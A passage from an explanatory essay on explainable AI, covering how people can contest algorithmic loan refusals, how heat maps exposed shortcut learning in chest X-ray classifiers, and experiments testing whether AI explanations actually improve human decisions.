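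Wrong data are a simpler ground for contesting a refusal. If the lender recorded a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can prove the error and ask the lender to rerun the model. If the corrected data produce an approval, the lender would have to question its own model to refuse her again. To contest the refusal this way, she needs to see the data and learn the model's result for the corrected values.

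She may also have *overruling evidence*, which means relevant facts that the model didn't use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating. Her professor can consider her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, whereas a model uses only a fixed set of inputs. The researchers prove that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. Lenders have no model for every document an applicant might send, so a person would have to judge how much weight to give each one.

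Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this evidence. The case is strong for personal data, because the CJEU confirmed that people can check it, and reasonable for additional evidence, because Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their point of view. It is much weaker for predictive multiplicity, because they infer that right from a passage about reducing errors in the GDPR's preamble, and the CJEU did not mention it. They accept that training many models and answering every submission would be expensive, but doubt that a lender that can't do this should automate the decision.

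### What a counterfactual can prove

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are slightly more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they look only for evidence strong enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should reverse the decision. The applicant who could have had 1,382 but not 1,344 fails this stricter test, but she surely deserves a review.

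Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough for a challenge, because race is not a legitimate reason to reject someone, even if it is predictive. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left such ethical objections aside. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, challenged employers' use of personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that better results would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition had affected his results and didn't matter for the work.

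A counterfactual can also help someone show that a general pattern doesn't apply to him. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun, but would not have predicted it if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can argue that the model is probably wrong about him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why the counterfactual matters. Data errors are harder to find this way. A credit applicant would discover a wrong debt figure only if the counterfactual included debt, so Huang and Grote think the lender should simply show the applicant her file.

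The counterfactuals that help people contest decisions are rarely the ones that help with recourse. Advice on what to do next should cover things people can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. Discrimination may also appear only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can easily pick one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

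Huang and Grote want applicants to choose which questions to ask about a refusal. Each would get a limited number of queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Case workers would be expensive, and people with more resources might use the answers to game the model. But an applicant could use a few well-chosen queries to test her own suspicion about why she was refused.

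*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes making this a legal right that people could use before filing a lawsuit. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions and sorted them by how much evidence the challengers had obtained about the system. Challengers with at least some evidence won 101 of their 109 resolved cases, and those with none won 1 of 11.

These figures don't show that access helps challengers win, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong claims may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded every case himself, and he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of their case. Many of the enforcement actions he included were successes by his own definition, such as settlements above $50,000. The clearest result is that evidence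 is little use without a legal claim. In six disputes with online platforms, challengers had full access but lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

### A true reason that does not help

A true explanation can be useless even to an applicant who accepts the decision. Arunkumar describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model given the rules and the application explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

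The rules in this example are transparent, since anyone can read them. The problem arises because the refusal has two independent grounds. An explanation shows the applicant how to avoid refusal only if it cites at least one fact from each ground. When the grounds share no facts, citing facts from only one of them is never enough.

Arunkumar checked how often this happens in simplified versions of seven rule systems, four for access to software and three for American public benefits. In six of them, at least 95% of the refusals with several grounds had no single true reason that was enough. The exception was the system where all the grounds involved the same fact, a person's role in a project. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants face the problem.

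He then had 20 language models explain refusals. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered one ground, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. For refusals with several grounds, the strongest commercial models cited a set of facts that the person could change to reverse the refusal 92% to 99% of the time, while the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. The commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more grounds. Nearly all the weaker models did better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

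A reviewer who only asks whether the stated reasons are true will miss this failure. When Arunkumar asked three language models that question, their ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model reached 0.97. Sometimes nothing the applicant could do would work. In the three benefit systems, facts that applicants can't change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the cases with several grounds.

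Credit scores are often more flexible, because a better value for one variable can offset a worse value for another. In the points table, an applicant with 45 points can gain the missing 5 in several ways. But if the bank also refuses anyone below a minimum income, she could reach 50 points by lowering her debts and still be refused. An American lender could give her four true reasons and leave out a fifth that is enough by itself to block her application. The kind of statement the CJEU suggested would avoid this, provided the lender first reruns the whole decision with the proposed change to check that it would have changed the outcome.

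## Chest X-ray classifiers and heat maps

A refused borrower can understand advice to lower her debt because debt means the same thing in every application. The inputs to a chest X-ray classifier have no such fixed meaning. A neural network typically receives an X-ray as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with a number for the brightness of each. The pixel in row 100, column 80 may show a rib in one patient and lung in another, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how the network's output changes with that pixel's brightness. Counterfactuals are little more useful, because the smallest change that reverses an image classifier's answer is often a set of scattered alterations too faint to see.

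During training, image networks form variables that are more useful than single pixels. In a *convolutional network*, small filters pass over the image, with those in the first layers responding to simple patterns such as edges and later layers combining these into more complicated features. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, needed such features even to fit a logistic regression to X-rays, because single pixels have no stable meaning. They used 1,024 features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The regression was only a weighted sum, but a doctor could not have interpreted it without knowing what each feature stood for.

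### How a program computes a heat map

Researchers usually explain image classifiers with a *heat map*, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly led to the output. The simplest kind uses each pixel's *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. Suppose an image had only two pixels, and the network's pneumonia score was 3 × the first + 1 × the second. The gradients would be 3 and 1, so the map would colour the first pixel more strongly. In a deep network the gradients differ from image to image, but a program can calculate all of them in one pass backwards through the layers.

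A gradient shows only the effect of a tiny change. If a network's pneumonia score is already near its maximum, slightly brightening a cloudy patch may not alter the score, even if the patch is the reason for it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used a refinement called Expected Gradients, which gradually blends a reference X-ray into the patient's and measures the gradients along the way. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the two images, then averages the results over many blends and references. Like SHAP, the method compares one case with a chosen group, in this study the COVID-negative training images.

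*Grad-CAM*, one of the most common methods, works with features instead of pixels. In DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that many X-ray researchers use, the last convolutional layer divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and records how active each of 1,024 features is in each cell. Grad-CAM then takes these steps:

1. For each feature, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the feature became slightly more active, averaged over the grid. This is the feature's weight.
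2. In each cell, it multiplies every feature's activity by the feature's weight and adds up the results. Negative totals become zero.
3. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the cells with the highest totals most strongly.

This invented example has two features and four cells.

| Cell | Activity of feature A (weight 2) | Activity of feature B (weight −1) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
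| Upper left | 0 | 3 | 0 − 3 = −3, so 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Lower left | 3 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map would be hottest at the lower left, mainly because of feature A, but it would not show whether feature A responds to fluid in the lung or to a wire across the chest. A real map would also be blurred, because each cell in its 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels.

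### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the wrong cues

Heat maps have been most useful for finding faults. In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that these teams had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even in the lettering on the images, would then separate the two groups perfectly.

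To test this suspicion, DeGrave and colleagues assembled two collections. The first imitated the earlier studies, with 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 other images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain and had 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. They report AUCs of about 0.99 on held-back images from the same collection, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other collection.

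The sources of the Spanish collection also differed, although it was meant to be safer. The X-ray beam had passed from front to back in 58% of the COVID-19 images and 5% of the others. Hospitals often use this view for sicker patients, and a network can easily recognise it. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. Counting only the patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

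The heat maps suggested why performance had dropped. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. The team also trained networks to alter COVID-negative images to look positive, and positive images to look negative. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the letters and borders too.

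The researchers then checked these leads by editing X-rays. When they replaced the letter on one negative image with a letter from a positive one, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another image, where they tend to appear in COVID-19 images, also raised the estimated probability more than random changes did, though only to about 1%.

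This is probably the best case for post-hoc explanation, because nobody had to take the heat maps on trust. Still, Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays but that its problems become clear only over many. At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

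Pneumonia detectors had shown a similar fault earlier. John Zech explains in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* that he and his colleagues trained a network on images pooled from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The network learned to recognise which system an image came from. This improved its predictions on the pooled data, but not at a new hospital system.

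### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, both all at once and layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so any map that explains its output should change. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

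Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods that failed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Both are popular because they produce sharp pictures, but their maps mostly trace edges. On a chest X-ray, such a map could outline the ribs and heart even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

The result of this test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object and trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network. A failure on one dataset therefore doesn't rule a method out. A pass shows only that the map changes with the network, not that the map is correct.

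### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. Grad-CAM did best overall, but every method located the signs less accurately than a second group of radiologists did. The gap was widest for signs that were small or irregularly shaped. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* concludes that heat maps are not ready for practical use.

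Newer networks have not closed the gap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, a *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The table shows how often the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists outlined.

| Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
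|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the networks were developed | 48.7% | 18.8% | – |
| Stanford | 54.1% | 36.8% | – |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 32.7% | 22.4% | – |
| 520 Stanford findings also marked by other radiologists | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |

DenseNet-121's heat maps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time in NIH's images, but the heart is a large target near the middle of the picture. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in seven models trained to match images with text. The models' maps were reasonable for large, well-defined findings and much worse for small or diffuse ones.

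These comparisons measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network relied on the letter in the corner, a faithful map would highlight the letter and count as a miss. A map that always highlighted the lungs might score better while hiding the fault. Clinicians' ratings have the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, although 9% visibly highlighted irrelevant marks. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, so the ratings don't show whether a map would help a doctor notice a mistake.

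### Models that write reports

Many newer systems are *vision-language models*, which take both images and text and can write a full radiology report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained on about six million pairs of images and reports. This model was the only one in the report's comparison to pass a simulated version of the British radiologists' exam. Its developers also examined Grad-CAM maps that change with the question a user asks. This is useful, but a map can change with the question and still highlight regions that have no influence on the answer.

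Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid small patches of an X-ray to find out which ones changed a model's answer. They then compared those patches with the model's *attention*, the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. An attention map is faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the regions that change the answer when hidden. None of the six vision-language models they tested met both conditions, including three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

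The first condition needs testing because a language model can often guess a likely answer from the wording of the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes this point in its title. A heat map would not explain an answer guessed this way, whichever part of the image it highlighted. Hiding patches is also an imperfect test, because an X-ray with a blank square is unlike the images the model was trained on. SHAP has a similar problem, because it can test a credit model on people who could not exist.

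Developers can also train a model to mark the region of the image that supports each finding. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) trained a report-writing model more on the examples where it performed worst. The overlap between the regions it marked and the correct ones rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it made 18.6% fewer unsupported statements. A radiologist can check such a report faster. But the region is another output, trained to match human markings, so it could be correct even if the model reached its finding in some other way.

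### A location is not a reason

Even a perfectly faithful heat map doesn't show what the network detected in the highlighted area. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the disease. Researchers have found networks relying on the drain in two of the main public X-ray collections, and similar behaviour in models that match images with text. A heat map over the upper chest may cover the edge of the lung, the leaked air and the tube, and a radiologist would naturally assume that the network had detected the air.

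Some shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness, affect the whole picture, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each recognise a single irrelevant property to test whether that property could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. Differences in sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public collection. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem.

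*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model does not necessarily use a misleading pattern in its training data. Even if researchers can work out which hospital an X-ray came from using the model's internal activity, the model may not rely on that information for a diagnosis. To find out whether it does, they have to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. *RoentMod* (2025) automates such edits on real X-rays, and its results suggest that current models trained to predict many findings at once may use one finding as a shortcut to another.

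Other researchers are trying to identify what the network detected. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier whose training data included a drain in every pneumothorax case. The method separates the network's activity into features and shows an AI model a row of X-rays, highlighting where one feature is strongest. The AI model then rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly irrelevant cue). If the highlighted places all contain a tube, the feature probably detects tubes. A single heat map could not establish this, and even the new label is still a guess until someone tests it. A concept bottleneck would avoid the guessing by making the network base its predictions on findings that people have named in advance.

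### Testing instead of explaining

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods offer a "false hope" of explaining individual diagnoses. A hot region can contain both relevant and irrelevant details, and doctors tend to assume that the network used the details they would have used. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research suggests that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. Instead of relying on explanations, she and her colleagues recommended thorough validation, meaning tests of how well a system works on many kinds of patients.

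The philosopher Alex John London defends this position by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed it would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths. He wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after tests on several populations and against current practice.

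London also disputes the usual lesson of the asthma case. He thinks the model's estimate was correct for patients under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use it for admissions, which nobody had validated it for. He is right, but the readable model was still needed. A trial of the model as an admission tool could have revealed the problem only by sending some asthmatics home, whereas the rule and the curve revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

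The comparison with drugs is also limited because aspirin's mechanism doesn't change, whereas a company can retrain its network and a hospital can buy a new scanner. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset. Hospitals can respond by testing repeatedly, and London recommends continued checks after a system enters use.

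Repeated tests can still miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a detector relying on those cues might pass an external test. Tests can also miss rare failures. The Stanford test set in the 2026 Grad-CAM study has 720 X-rays. If a fault affected one X-ray in a thousand, a sample of that size would have about a 49% chance of not including it.

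An average can also hide common failures. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax patients in a test already have a drain. A network that detects 95% of these patients, but only 60% of those without a drain, would detect 88% overall. The patients without a drain are the ones who most need the diagnosis. Separate results for the two groups would reveal the fault, but someone first has to suspect that drains matter. Heat maps and edited images can raise that suspicion, so they are a good way to decide what to validate.

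Even with a validated network, a doctor still has to decide about each patient. If the network reports a 92% chance of pneumothorax and the radiologist sees none, its average accuracy is some reason to look again, but she can't use it to tell whether the network is wrong in this case. A reliable explanation might help her decide. But comparisons with radiologists' markings suggest that when a heat map misses the air around the lung, the network could be wrong, or only the map could be. Only experiments with doctors can show whether seeing the map improves their decisions.

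### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

Defenders of validation object that nobody demands a faithful explanation from a radiologist. She can point to a shadow and name it, but she cannot report how her brain recognised it, and any explanation she gives may be a rationalisation. London argues that clinicians' judgements often rest on associations as hidden from others as a network's. If patients accept this from doctors, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine for the same reason.

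The objection works well against a demand to understand every step of a network's calculation, which no doctor could meet, but less well against a demand to check for shortcuts. We already have good reason to believe that radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from the style of a letter in the corner, because we know how they trained and can ask them about a doubtful case. Nobody could assume the same about the COVID-19 networks. One faulty network can also repeat its mistake in every hospital that buys it, while radiologists' mistakes vary more from person to person. And testing a network with a thousand edited copies of an X-ray is much easier than testing a radiologist that way, so some extra scrutiny takes little effort.

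The reasonable amount of scrutiny depends on what the system does without a doctor. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a program only moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, a radiologist still reads each one. If a program cleared normal X-rays by itself and had learned to detect pneumothorax by looking for drains, it could miss an untreated case, and the patient could go home without a radiologist having seen the image.

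## DARPA's programme and experiments on whether explanations help people

In May 2017, the American defence agency DARPA began a four-year programme to develop AI systems that could explain themselves to their users. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) describes two kinds of intended user. An intelligence analyst gets recommendations from a program that searches huge collections of images and video, and has to reject its false alarms. An operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions and has to judge which missions the vehicles can handle. Both need to know when to trust the system.

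DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still highly accurate, and it expected these aims to conflict. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart that puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. They call the chart "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. Researchers have since measured the gap in accuracy on tables of data, and it is often only a few percentage points.

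Eleven teams built the models and designed the interfaces that presented explanations to users. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to test their work. Each system's evaluation was to compare four groups of people: those who saw full explanations, partial explanations or none, and those who used a standard system that could not produce explanations.

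Matt Turek of DARPA reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Some techniques made models more accurate. One checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised its accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

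Turek also lists the more surprising result that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. This would be important if it held generally, because catching the AI's mistakes is a major reason to keep a person involved. He gives no figures for it, and independent experiments have mostly found otherwise.

### Liking, trusting, predicting and deciding

An explanation may please people, increase their trust in the system, help them predict what it will do, or improve their decisions. DARPA's evaluation plan had separate measures for these effects because an explanation can have one without the others. In one of the programme's studies, radiologists were shown a classifier's answers about pneumothorax, explained with similar X-rays from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the classifier's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition.

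Trust in an AI system is useful only when the system is reliable. *Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. In this invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 applications with an AI that is right about 80 of them.

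| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 70 | 76 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 6 | 12 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 76 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 14 = 84 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

With explanations, she agrees with the AI 12 more times but doesn't make more correct decisions. Researchers who measured only trust or agreement would count this as a success. To improve her decisions, the explanations would have to help her tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

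### Why seeing the model did not help people correct it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In the experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two input variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The predictions were almost identical in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

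In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, by accepting the model's price.

The last two apartments in the experiment were unusual. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, and also made larger errors on a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People with no model did best on the two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the country, had similar results.

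The weights probably distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

These results don't contradict the pneumonia case. The researchers who found the asthma error were examining the model itself, whereas these participants were paid a fixed fee to estimate the prices of a series of apartments and had little reason to study the weights. Transparency can help people check a model before it is used, even if showing the model's workings with every prediction does not help the people who use it later.

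### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that persuades people to agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy in such a test, but leaving the decision to the AI would raise it further.

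Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI models that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, which either LIME or one of the researchers had picked out. For test questions, it was a short written argument. On the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy too high to reach by always following the AI.

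On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. As in the loan example, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer helped people on the cases it got wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to them and they learned to be careful.

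The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to accept its doubtful answers, but no more accurate overall. On beer reviews, 70% of people still found the AI's help useful when it included this kind of explanation with highlights chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

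The admission test is probably the most like using a modern chatbot of these tasks. The researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and people saw the argument for whichever answer the AI gave. A language model can also produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and a reader who can't solve the problem herself may have no way to tell a good argument from a bad one.

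### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. They saw some AI predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

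Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points, according to The Hospitalist.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models. For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the model's predictions.

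DeGrave's team had used similar maps to find faults in COVID-19 detectors, but they could check their suspicions by editing X-rays. Each clinician in Jabbour's study saw only six cases with AI predictions and could not run any tests. A clinician who saw a map highlight the wrong place could reasonably blame the map and still trust the prediction. The study was an online survey, and clinicians treating real patients might be more careful or have less time.

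Explanations also add little in some studies where the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they examined, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias.

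### Results across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people working alone, and against whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

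| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI without explanations | +0.65 | −0.21 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how to divide a task between people and AI.

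This is good evidence that simply adding an explanation does not reliably help, but it doesn't show that every kind of explanation is useless. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also treats all explanations as one category, so the average could hide the effect of a useful kind. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

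Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the same researchers used the same design to test how well fake hotel reviews were detected, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

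Most of these experiments predate current AI assistants, which are better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, people will now more often make results worse by overruling the AI. Explanations would prevent this only if they helped people judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

### Whether faithful explanations are easier to understand

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that the explanations were unfaithful to the models. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of faithfulness by controlling it exactly. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak or valley that determined its class, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked where the AI had supposedly found its evidence.

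For one group, the highlighted region matched the real peak or valley completely. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each. They then predicted its answers for 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the real evidence | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
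|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Faithfulness mattered, since people who saw maps with 70% overlap or less did little better than guessing. The study was too small to show whether people really did worse with 85% overlap than with 100%. But even completely faithful maps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the rest stayed close to chance. The map showed where to look, but people still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Only 12 of the 23 could describe this rule afterwards.

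People were also poor judges of their own understanding. More than a third of those with the least faithful maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they could barely predict it. How people rated their understanding was related to their performance only when the maps were completely faithful, and then only weakly to moderately.

The task was artificial so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A radiologist, by contrast, might recover from a misplaced heat map because she knows what a collapsed lung looks like. The overlap percentages also can't be compared directly with the faithfulness scores researchers calculate for methods such as SHAP, so the study doesn't show how faithful a real explanation has to be.

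### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Experiments like these are rare in the field. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study.

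The true share may be somewhat higher, because a keyword search can miss studies that use other terms. Some papers, such as those with proofs about what an attribution can reveal, need no human study. But any claim that a method makes a model understandable is a claim about people, and Miller's warning that experts are bad at judging what will help a layperson suggests that developers can't rely on their own impressions.

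### When explanations help

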